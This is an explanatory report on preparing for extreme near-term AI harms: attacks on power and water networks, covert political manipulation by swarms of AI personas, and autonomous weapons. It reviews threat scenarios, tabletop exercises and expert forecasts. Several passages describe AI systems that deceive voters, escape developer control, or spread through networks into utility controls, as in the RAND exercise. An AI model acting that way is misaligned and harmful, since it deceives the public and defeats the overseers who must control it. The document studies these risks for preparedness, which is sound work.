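# Preparing for extreme near-term harms from AI: attacks on infrastructure, mass political manipulation and autonomous weapons

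## The three harms and what counts as extreme

Extreme near-term harms from artificial intelligence (AI) are very large losses of life, wealth or political freedom that AI could cause, or help people to cause, within a few years. Researchers and governments worry about three in particular: attacks on the networks that run power, water and other essential services; covert manipulation of a whole electorate; and weapons that pick and attack targets without a person deciding. "Near-term" means possible with the systems of late 2026, or with those that developers will probably build by about the end of 2029. Much of the literature looks five years ahead, but AI changes so fast that forecasts for the last two of those years are mostly guesswork.

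An AI model is a program that uses patterns learned from data to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as text or computer code. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An AI agent is a model that has been given software tools and set to carry out a task over many steps. Developers safeguard their models by training them to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use them and banning accounts. These safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it, and nobody can recall it afterwards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use most of these terms in much the same way in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to guide.

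### Ordinary and extreme forms

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would quickly endanger life or the economy, such as power, water, hospitals and communications. An intrusion is unauthorised access to a network. If a thief breaks into a water company's office network and copies its customer records, some customers may lose money to fraud, but the water keeps flowing. Disruption is the loss of the service itself, and it may or may not follow an intrusion. In the extreme form, a whole region loses electricity for days or weeks, while hospital generators run out of fuel, water pumps stop and phones go dead.

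The blackout differs from the theft in two ways. First, it requires access to operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. The entry for *operational technology* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, also includes building management and fire control systems. Second, its severity depends on how long the operators need to restore the service. A power cut that the utility fixes within an hour is not an extreme harm.

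Political manipulation also ranges from ordinary to extreme. A deepfake is AI-generated audio or video of people saying or doing things they never said or did. An ordinary case is one fake recording of a candidate, posted a week before a vote. It may do some damage, but the candidate can hear it and respond. An influence operation is a covert, organised attempt to change the opinions or behaviour of a population. It becomes extreme when it is large enough to decide a close national election before voters find out about it.

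A persuasion effect is the average change in stated opinion or vote intention that a message or conversation causes, measured in points on a stated scale. If an operation raises a candidate's support by 2 percentage points among the people it reaches, and it reaches one voter in twenty, the candidate gains a tenth of a point overall, provided the effect lasts until polling day. That would change the result only in a very close race, so an effect that is strong in an experiment may still be too small to change an election.

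An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This definition closely follows *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross. Such a weapon compares what its sensors detect with a general "target profile" and strikes when the two match, so the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. A drone that a soldier steers onto a vehicle by watching its camera feed is a guided weapon, not an autonomous one, even if software steadies its flight, because the soldier has chosen the target.

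The extreme form of this harm is large numbers of autonomous weapons choosing human beings as targets. A single one sent against radar stations in an empty desert is far from that. The number matters because no crew has to decide on each attack, so one order could start thousands. The kind of target also matters, regardless of the number. The ICRC has recommended that states ban autonomous weapons designed or used against people, ban unpredictable ones, and strictly limit the rest.

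### Putting a number on "extreme"

Words like "large" and "long" leave the boundary of "extreme" vague. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) tries to set it more precisely. The paper, by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, calls for developers to test models for dangerous abilities. It counts a harm as extreme if, for example, it kills tens of thousands of people, does economic or environmental damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars, or seriously disrupts the social and political order.

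California's legislature set a much lower bar in SB 53, a 2025 law on companies that train frontier models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight. An official analysis for the California State Assembly gives the same two figures. An earlier Assembly analysis gives a draft threshold of 100 people,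 so legislators halved that number while drafting the bill.

A third measure is the five-level severity scale on which Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate AI risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

| Yardstick | People | Money | Political harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues, "extreme" | Tens of thousands dead | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Yes, by example, with no number |
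| California's SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | Absent |
| Saeri and colleagues, "catastrophic" | More than 1 million dead | More than $100 billion | "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" |

The 2023 threshold is at least 200 times higher than California's for deaths and at least 100 times higher for financial losses. On the experts' scale, deaths and losses that both exceed California's threshold can fall into different bands. Sixty deaths would count as "substantial" harm, a band that runs from 1 to 99 casualties, while a loss of $2 billion would count as "severe", the more serious band. The gap between the 2023 threshold and California's is easier to defend given their different purposes. SB 53 mostly obliges companies to publish and report, and a light duty can reasonably start at a lower level of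 harm. Shevlane and colleagues had in mind decisions as serious as stopping a training run.

A long regional blackout could pass both tests, though the Californian one has gaps. Its clause on cyberattacks does not apply if human hackers direct the attack throughout and use a frontier model as their assistant, however many people die. Its money test may also exclude the wages and sales that a region loses during the blackout, because the final text counts damage to or loss of property, whereas the earlier draft counted damage to "rights in money or property".

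Autonomous weapons could kill tens of thousands of people in a large war, but most of these weapons would probably fall outside SB 53. The law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, far more than a drone's targeting software is likely to need. It also exempts lawful activity of the federal government, which includes much of what the US military does. A weapon that killed a few people at a time over many months might never cause a single incident large enough to meet the law's threshold.

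Of the three harms, political manipulation is the hardest to measure in deaths and dollars. An operation that swings a national election may kill nobody and break nothing, so it would score zero on both. One could add later consequences, such as a war that the winner starts, but then the severity of the operation would depend on what a government did years afterwards. Counting the votes that moved does not help much either, since candidates openly move votes in ordinary campaigns. Bengio and colleagues define manipulation as changing someone's beliefs or behaviour without their full awareness or understanding. That concealment makes it wrong, and the scale of the wrong depends on who ends up holding power.

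SB 53 does not mention political manipulation. Shevlane and colleagues allow for it, giving as examples a war between states, a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse and the widespread disempowerment of publics and governments. But "significant erosion" has no unit of measurement, and many people would say it had happened before chatbots existed. Saeri and colleagues conceded that the anchors on their scale might not be equivalent, and that authoritarian lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. They also warned that some experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to count.

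It is sensible to keep the 2023 figures for blackouts and weapons, with California's as a lower legal threshold, and to judge political harm separately, by whether a covert operation could plausibly decide who governs a country. People will disagree about how to apply this test to particular cases, but it at least takes political harm into account.

### Why these three belong together

The grouping is based on *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report that grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017. The report sorts threats by what an attacker damages. Digital security concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems. Physical security concerns physical attacks on people or infrastructure. Political security concerns a society's ability to discuss public matters truthfully and freely, and to carry out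 just policies by legitimate means.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) acknowledges that its categories of digital, physical and political security overlap. For example, a hacker who attacks a power grid uses digital means to cause physical damage, perhaps for political reasons. The categories also cover more than the three harms in this report. Political security, for instance, includes a government's automated surveillance of its own citizens.

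The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, sorts harms by cause. It puts propaganda under malicious use, but autonomous weapons and cyberwarfare under "AI race", because it argues that competition pushes nations to hurry. This grouping includes wars that spiral out of control because the weapons act ever faster, which Brundage and colleagues deliberately left out. Sorting by target is still more useful for preparation, because a power company, an election authority and an army defend different things under different laws, and most of the work has to happen inside those bodies.

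All three harms have long been limited by the labour they require, and AI loosens that limit. Breaking into many networks used to take many skilled hackers, running thousands of fake personas took an office full of writers, and attacking many targets from the air took many pilots. An organiser had to find these people, pay them and trust them to keep quiet, whereas anyone who has AI software that can do the work can copy it. Brundage and colleagues call a system "scalable" if more computing power or more copies let it complete many more instances of a task. They expected scalable systems to ease attackers' usual trade-off between a careful attack on a few targets and a crude attack on many. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) also observe that AI systems can be copied, possibly millions of times.

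Copying an AI program helps least with autonomous weapons, because each copy still needs an airframe and an explosive charge. A hacking agent needs computing time and a way into the target system, while a fake persona needs an account that the platform has not closed and someone willing to listen to it.

The three harms have much less in common in who causes them, who suffers and which laws apply. States and professional criminals attack networks for espionage, sabotage or ransom, and the victims may be bystanders, such as patients in a hospital whose systems fail. Hacking is a crime under statutes such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Brundage and colleagues noted that such laws are hard to enforce across borders and that it is hard to establish who was behind an attack.

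Autonomous weapons are mainly a military matter, although the Islamic State and Hamas had already attacked with non-automated drones by 2018. The victims include both soldiers and civilians. International humanitarian law, the rules on how parties may fight in an armed conflict, applies to these weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) insists that the law's duties fall on the humans who use a weapon, never on the weapon itself.

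Governments, political parties and hired firms can run influence operations, and unlike most victims, the people they target may never learn that anyone has wronged them. The law is weakest in this area because democracies protect political speech, and a foreign agency using an invented name can post the same sentence that a citizen may lawfully post.

### Four conditions for harm

Each of these harms requires four conditions at once: a system capable of doing the damage; someone willing to use it that way, or a system that acts unasked; an exposed target; and a response too weak to stop or contain the harm. For the blackout, an AI agent must be able to break into a utility's control network, and somebody must send it there or it must stray there by itself. The operational technology must be within reach, and the operators must fail to notice the intruder, shut it out or go back to manual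 control. The first two conditions resemble what Shevlane and colleagues call the ingredients of extreme risk: dangerous capabilities together with either misuse or misalignment, in which a system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. They advise treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned. This is a prudent rule for a company deciding whether to release a model, but a poor guide to how likely the harm is. Shevlane and colleagues also point out that even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause extreme harm often fail.

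Most evidence bears on only one or two of the conditions. A test on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attackers or defenders, measures capability, but not whether anyone wants to attack a real utility or how well that utility would cope. The record of a real intrusion shows that an attacker was willing and a target was exposed, though the owner may have since secured it.

The response includes much more than safeguards on the model, and part of it is resilience, the ability to resist, absorb and recover from harm, whatever its source. Spare transformers, paper ballots and manual controls all add to resilience, and they are just as useful after a storm or an attack by human hackers. How much a government or utility can do in advance depends on the preparation window, which is the time between a dangerous capability appearing in a restricted model and becoming available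 without safeguards, for example in an open-weight model. Officials may use up that window if they wait for proof, but they may lock in a poor policy if they act early. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma in the 2026 safety report. One attempt to address it is an if-then commitment, a promise made in advance to take a stated safety measure if a stated capability appears. For instance, a developer might promise to withhold a model from the public if it can take over a well-defended test network unaided.

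## Threat scenarios: how each harm could become extreme

A threat scenario is a chain of events, each making the next possible, that could lead to a harm. Researchers have published such scenarios for all three harms. In the table below, "observed" means something has happened outside a laboratory, "tested" means researchers have produced it in an experiment or simulation, and "supposed" means it rests on argument alone.

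| Harm | Link in the chain | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Access to a network | Observed |
| | Control of equipment | Observed with human attackers |
| | Loss of service | Observed, with power cuts lasting hours |
| | Failure of dependent services | Supposed for a cyberattack on a whole region |
| | Recovery that takes days or weeks | Supposed for a region's power supply |
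| Manipulation | Many AI-run personas that seem independent | Tested in simulations |
| | False consensus | Supposed for a whole electorate |
| | Lost trust or a changed result | Supposed |
| Weapons | Cheap mass production | Observed for small attack drones, most of them remotely controlled |
| | Mass killing by a small group | Supposed, though small drone attacks have happened |
| | Escalation too fast for commanders to stop | Supposed |

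In all three chains the evidence thins out towards the end, where the harm becomes extreme.

### From a break-in to a long blackout

A well-known 2015 blackout scenario from Lloyd's, the London insurance market, does not involve AI. In it, hackers shut down parts of the US power grid, leaving 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC, without power. *UK Govt. Warns on Growing AI Cyber Threats* (2026), a blog post, lists the expected results as more deaths as health and safety systems fail, closed ports, water shortages as electric pumps stop, and transport chaos.

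In the nearest real event, in the same year, a Russian military hacking unit cut off power to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine for several hours. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues use this case in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), the full paper behind the CAIS grouping of harms by cause. The attack proves that hackers can reach power equipment through a computer network and interrupt service. It provides little evidence about the effects of a long outage because the power came back so soon, and the Lloyd's scenario involves roughly 400 times as many people.

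A long power outage, whatever its cause, would almost certainly make other services fail. In 2025, Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) ran an exercise in which participants worked with the grid operator, Elering, to respond to a simulated cyberattack that threatened the whole country's electricity. RIA writes in *‘In the worst case, we could be without electricity for days’* that heating, light, running water, internet access and supplies of food and fuel depend on the power system. Problems can also spread between organisations that rely on the same few technology suppliers. After its own exercise, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a US group, recommended reducing that concentration. The speed of recovery is harder to predict, and depends on whether operators can trust their control systems again and have spares for anything that broke.

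Most intrusions stop before anyone loses service, often because the intruder is a thief who wants records to sell or a spy who wants to remain unnoticed. Causing a blackout is harder, since operational technology often sits on a separate network from the office computers, and the equipment differs from plant to plant. Hendrycks and colleagues think that physically damaging critical infrastructure takes so much skill and effort that perhaps only states can do it. Operators may also notice the intruder in time, or run the plant by hand.

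Fear of retaliation also holds states back. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such attacks are rare because they are acts of war and bring a full military response. Their example from Ukraine fits this poorly, because Russia faced no such response. But the two countries were already in conflict over eastern Ukraine, so Russia risked less than it would have in peacetime.

AI could lower two of these barriers. An agent could supply skills that the attacker lacks, and it could help the attacker hide, which would weaken the threat of retaliation. It would not give a thief or a spy a reason to black out a city. The Paris Peace Forum (2026), which convenes governments and companies on global problems, argues in a white paper that policymakers can now assume that attackers use AI, and that the more important questions are how much capability AI adds and with what effects. The evidence on those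 questions is poor. Defenders also have AI, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave open which side will gain more.

### From fake personas to a false majority

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) sets out the main scenario for mass political manipulation. Its 22 authors include computer scientists, psychologists and the journalist Maria Ressa, and it has since been published in *Science*. The paper defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying tone and content, adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

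Older networks of fake accounts posted similar text at similar times, which is how platforms caught them. Each persona in an AI swarm would have its own history, way of speaking and daily routine, and could answer criticism and hold long conversations. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) applies the idea to African politics, where personas could borrow the cultural and political cues of a particular community. It also cites simulations in which many agents stay coordinated while behaving differently from one another.

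The false consensus depends on the way people learn from each other. According to Schroeder and colleagues, citizens adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence. Relying on peers is often sensible. If 100 people each estimate a quantity and their errors are independent, the errors mostly cancel, and the typical error of the average is a tenth of one person's. But if one operator writes all 100 estimates, the average is no better than a single guess. A reader who believes the 100 accounts are 100 people will still trust it as much as an average of independent estimates.

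A swarm could then shift enough votes to change a close result, or destroy trust in the result whatever the votes were. In the second case, Schroeder and colleagues imagine personas spreading doubts about electoral commissions, courts and statistics offices until the public tolerates "emergency" measures, such as postponing an election or rejecting a certified count, which would decide who governs without changing any votes. Exposing a swarm might not help much. Some operators might even welcome it, since people who learn that many accounts are fake may stop believing the real ones and start accusing real people of being bots. Public warnings about swarms could have some of the same effect.

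Earlier campaigns give reason for doubt. Russia's Internet Research Agency, which employed people to run fake accounts, ran a campaign on Twitter around the 2016 US election. Schroeder and colleagues report that one percent of users saw 70% of its content, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They see this as a sign of how slow and costly human operators are, and expect AI to remove that limit. This only partly resolves the doubt, because the existing posts reached so few people that a shortage of posts was not the obvious problem. A swarm of AI agents would have to get into communities that the Russian accounts never reached, and then get people there to listen. Schroeder and colleagues think agents that can map social networks could do this, but nobody has shown it for a whole electorate.

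Schroeder and colleagues call their pathways to harm conditional. People may move to smaller groups or return to news outlets that they can hold to account. Platforms earn money from attention, so they have a reason to act before users leave in disgust, although Schroeder and colleagues expect them to keep fake activity at a tolerable level rather than remove it.

### Weapons that a few people could launch

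Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is the main proponent of the argument that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction. His argument depends on scalability, an idea that Brundage and colleagues later used too. Russell (2016), in *Robots in war*, argues that a million Kalashnikov rifles can kill a great many people only if a million soldiers carry them, and those soldiers need the support of something close to a whole state. A million autonomous weapons would need only a few people to buy and program them. Russell concludes that they would shift power from legitimate states towards terrorists and criminals. They would also suit a government that wanted to repress its own people, because nobody can bribe them or persuade them to show mercy.

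*AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) likewise finds a strong case for counting swarms of armed, fully autonomous drones as weapons of mass destruction. But the argument applies only to small, cheap weapons. A new American tank costs about $9 million, and removing the crew would not make it cheaper. Russell told Breaking Defense, a military news site, that there are far cheaper ways to flatten a city than with tanks.

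In November 2017 Russell and others released a short film, *Slaughterbots*, in which terrorists get hold of tiny killer drones developed by armies. Russell said in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Crowder, 2017) that officials had thought the concern was about robots taking over the world. The film was meant to show that anyone could launch as many of these weapons as they liked.

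Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, replied within weeks. His think tank, the Center for a New American Security, carries the opening of the article as *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He thought the technology real and the story science fiction. Mind Matters (2018) quotes the four assumptions that he found questionable or worse:

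- governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction;
- no effective defence against them exists;
- governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists;
- terrorists can organise large, coordinated attacks.

Russell and three colleagues answered Scharre in January 2018. *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes a passage in which they call the potential for mass destruction "an inescapable logical consequence of autonomy" and point out that factories were already mass-producing small lethal drones. They have proved largely right about manufacturing. Choussat (2026), an opinion piece that restates Russell's argument, puts the price of a drone with explosives at $500. States have so far bought such drones mainly to use against enemy forces, which doesn't quite match Scharre's first assumption.

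Defences have done better than the film suggested. Choussat concedes that only a few drones get past the jamming, guns, nets and interceptors now in use, though he regards the drones as immature technology. Those defences protect armies, but cities have few of them. Weaver, a computer security researcher, points out that police cannot carry secret military systems in their cars, and wants governments to fund research into civilian defences before anyone needs them.

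Logistics is the strongest part of the reply. Autonomous drones don't need pilots, but somebody still has to obtain, arm, store, position and launch them without the police noticing. A million drones at $500 each would cost $500 million. In early 2018, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (Scharre, 2018) described two recent attacks by armed groups, one using 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria and the other using three remote-controlled boats against an oil tanker in the Red Sea. Scharre expected larger and more autonomous attacks, but none large enough to count as mass destruction.

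Russell's argument therefore works better for states than for terrorists. A state already has the factories, depots and lorries, but it may lack soldiers willing to fire on a crowd. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for such soldiers. Even states cannot yet do everything he describes. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) says that swarming, in which many weapons coordinate with each other, is not yet fully mature. Scharre made a similar point about Ukraine on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Tens of thousands of drones were flying there, but mostly under remote control and without cooperating.

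### Wars that start too fast

Autonomous weapons could also kill on a large scale by starting or widening a war unintentionally. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "flash war", after the stock market's flash crash of 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to each other's sales and a trillion dollars of share value disappeared within minutes. In a flash war, one country's automated defences would respond to an error or a false alarm, the other country's would respond to that, and the exchange would grow before any commander could step in.

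Parts of this scenario already exist. Warships have had automatic modes for shooting down incoming missiles since at least the 1980s, and in 2003 American Patriot air defences were involved in friendly-fire incidents. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite a 2014 leak about MonsterMind, a US system for automatically blocking cyberattacks that might eventually have retaliated without human involvement. No two countries have let automated systems fight each other in the way the scenario requires.

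Scharre, who doubts the terrorist scenario, takes this one seriously. He told 80,000 Hours that stock exchanges now have circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too violently, and that war has nothing comparable. Commanders who prefer to keep people in charge may still feel forced to match a faster enemy, even one whose machines make worse decisions. But he thinks fighting at machine speed along an entire front may be several decades away, which would put it outside the near term. An accident between two automated defence systems could come sooner, because it needs far less technology.

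The usual historical example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 saw a warning of five incoming American missiles and reported it as a malfunction. Petrov knew the warning system was new, and he doubted the United States would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles. An automatic system of that period would have followed its programming. Whether a modern AI model would do better is an open question. Scharre's interviewer suggested that a model could have the same background knowledge as Petrov and that developers could train it to be cautious. Scharre prefers to leave such decisions to people, who can follow an order as vague as "defend yourself, but don't start a war".

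### When the harms combine

Suppose hackers black out a region during an election campaign while a swarm of fake personas spreads false stories about who did it. Without power, people would find it harder to check the stories, which would also make the repair harder to organise. If the attackers have hidden well, the government may also retaliate against the wrong country. Hendrycks and colleagues see this danger in any stealthy attack on infrastructure. In the foreword to its exercise report, the policy institute ISIS Malaysia (2026) describes a similar escalation from disinformation to attacks that disable critical infrastructure.

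Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, gives the general argument. Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, makes three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, the harms together will be much worse than the sum of what each would do alone, and the total could amount to a catastrophe. The middle claim matters most here. Bales supports it by arguing that some harms wear down a society's capacity to respond to others. He describes four ways in which this could happen:

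- unemployment and inequality cause unrest and weaken the state;
- repeated emergencies use up money, staff and attention, as Covid did in Britain;
- rich people can shield themselves from the damage, so they have little reason to act;
- disinformation leaves people unable to agree on what is wrong.

Exhaustion and disinformation could take hold within a few years. Inequality usually develops more slowly, so it is a weaker reason to prepare now.

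Bales claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve study. He defines catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is far worse than a regional blackout or a stolen election. He deliberately focuses on how things could go wrong, and sets aside the chance that AI will strengthen defences more than attacks. He also grants that harms can offset one another, for example if a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation.

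The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a formula common in national security work, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, and argues that AI may raise all three factors at once. If each rose by half, the risk would more than triple. But a large enough cut in any one factor would make the risk small, even if nobody could reduce the other two.

### Rehearsing a crisis

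*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of three exercises in which senior officials discussed how they would respond to a fictional crisis. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila ran the exercises with officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Each session had 15 to 20 participants, who played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented frontier model that the government had publicly backed and funded, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. Then a rival company released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer would no longer solve the problem.

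The officials had not agreed on when a rise in attacks became a national crisis, and spent time debating what they were facing that they could have spent responding. Their agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure was, so they could not decide what to protect first. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of its model's risks. Acting against that developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company.

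RAND's American exercise was more extreme. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour game designed for 10 to 16 people, who played the senior members of the US National Security Council. The players first faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the story, they learned that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled, which had spread through the world's networks and into equipment including water and power controls.

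The players wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and some of those responses were incompatible. They had no quick way to find out which of them was responsible. Many noted that most people able to analyse the agents worked for private companies, and the government also needed information from the owners of the affected networks. The players asked for secure communications, backup systems for critical infrastructure and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines. They believed the United States had not done the thinking such a plan would need.

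Gaps like these are the most useful result of an exercise, because officials can fix them whether or not the imagined attack happens. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, did so after its first AI exercise. Its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* describes a second exercise, in which AI companies and infrastructure operators tested a draft playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents.

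An exercise cannot show how likely the crisis is, because its designers decide in advance that the attack will succeed. A detailed scenario can even mislead people about the likelihood, because each added step makes the story easier to picture but is one more thing that has to happen. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an even chance of following from the one before, the chance that all five happen is about 3%. These numbers are only an illustration, as nobody knows the real ones. The scenario also describes just one route to a blackout or a stolen election, so the chance of reaching that outcome by any route is higher.

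## What experts and security agencies expect

AI has never blacked out a whole region or sent thousands of drones against a city, so nobody can work out the odds from past cases. Researchers ask specialists for estimates instead.

### The 2026 expert study

Saeri and colleagues gathered such estimates for 24 AI risks, from discrimination to environmental harm. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025 they put three rounds of questions to 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three. Of those who named an employer, 45% worked at universities, 5% in government and 4% at frontier AI companies.

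Experts judged severity only for the risks they claimed to know about. There were 84 who claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, and 96 in disinformation. For each risk they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", starts at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a comparable political harm. They did this once on the assumption that companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks ("business as usual"), and once assuming cost-effective efforts ("pragmatic mitigations"). These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

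| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, only five stayed above 10%, though all 24 stayed above 5%. These chances can't simply be added together, because one disaster could fall under several risks.

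Weapons and cyberattacks rank third for severity, nearly tied with the top two risks. When all 272 experts picked up to three risks that worried them most, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk. The risk closest to political manipulation, "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale", ranked third among these worries, at 22.1%, but is outside the top five for severity. With mitigations, its chance of catastrophe is between 5% and 10%. The "false information" in the table is a separate risk that covers AI systems misleading people by accident.

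The 21% figure for weapons and cyberattacks covers malicious software, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in a single entry, so it can't be split into a chance of a blackout and a chance of mass killing by drones. An expert who answered 20% may have been thinking mainly of an engineered virus.

The experts also rated how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy were, and ranked information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable. They agreed that the information sector, which includes broadcasting and telecommunications, was extremely vulnerable to disinformation, and that national security was extremely vulnerable to weapons and cyberattacks. The ratings are of little use for judging the risk to power and water, because Saeri and colleagues grouped utilities with shops, warehouses and transport.

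### What counted as a catastrophe

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the result as a 20% chance that, within five years, AI would either become dangerously capable with weapons or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions". But the study also counted financial losses above $100 billion as a catastrophe, even if nobody died. Under the scoring rule published by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, experts had to go by the highest level that any type of harm reached.

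Some experts spread that sum over the five years, or $20 billion a year, and one wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. At that rate, losses in the United States alone would pass $100 billion in five years, although only those caused by AI should count. Some of the 21% may therefore reflect many frauds and ransoms rather than a sudden disaster.

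By contrast, the scale rates election interference and blackouts too low. It lists "election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns" as minor harm, and an authoritarian takeover as severe. A covert operation that decided who governed one country would be an extreme harm, yet it might rank well below the top level. A power outage across several cities also counts as severe, unless it causes more than $100 billion in damage or kills more than a million people. The estimated chance of "catastrophe" therefore leaves out many of the events that this kind of preparation is for.

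The drop from 21% to 12% with mitigations is also hard to interpret. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of mitigations short, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies. They also point out that a high estimate can fall further than a low one.

### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with very good records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In May and June 2026 it asked them about a single AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The threshold for deaths is close to the one in California's law. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

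If the event happens at all, both experts and superforecasters thought there was a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. They put the chance by 2031 at 25%, which appears to assume the same condition. Multiplying that 25% by the chance that the event ever happens gives an overall chance by 2031 of 16% for experts and 18% for superforecasters, though these figures are approximate because multiplying two medians does not give an exact median.

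The forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems were the next most common answer. Because errors can happen without an attacker, these answers support preparing for failures as well as sabotage.

LEAP's closest question to political manipulation was about how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian. Two of them, China and Russia, now count as authoritarian on the index that the panel used, and the median expert expects roughly the same number in 2040. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a 25% chance of at least four and a 5% chance of at least five. Forecasters who expected higher numbers cited surveillance, censorship and repression. Governments mostly use these against their own citizens, so the forecasts are of little use for judging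 the risk of covert operations before a vote.

The cybercrime forecasts are more precise, but they measure financial losses. With slow AI progress, the median expert expects losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031. With rapid progress, the median forecast is $70 billion, and experts see a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. Many respondents expected fraud using deepfakes and personalised messages to drive the increase, which would not require attacks on physical infrastructure.

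Estimates fall steeply as the outcome gets worse. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years at 0.08% by 2030 if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. That would mean around 800 million deaths, so these estimates can't be compared directly with the 21% in the Delphi study.

### The British assessments

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) draws on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and public sources. Its analysts describe probability using terms from a standard government scale. A "remote chance" means at most about 5%, "unlikely" roughly 25–35%, a "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "likely" 55–75%, "highly likely" 80–90%, and "almost certain" 95% or more.

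The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, covered the following two years. The agency rated an increase in the volume and impact of cyberattacks as almost certain, and more advanced uses of AI as unlikely before 2025. It expected AI to help attackers most with deceiving people, for example through convincing emails that trick them into giving up a password. It expected novices to gain the most from this help, though from a low base. It expected AI to give attackers of every type little or no help in moving from one hacked machine to others on the same network. That step matters for infrastructure because an intruder often has to cross from office computers to operational technology.

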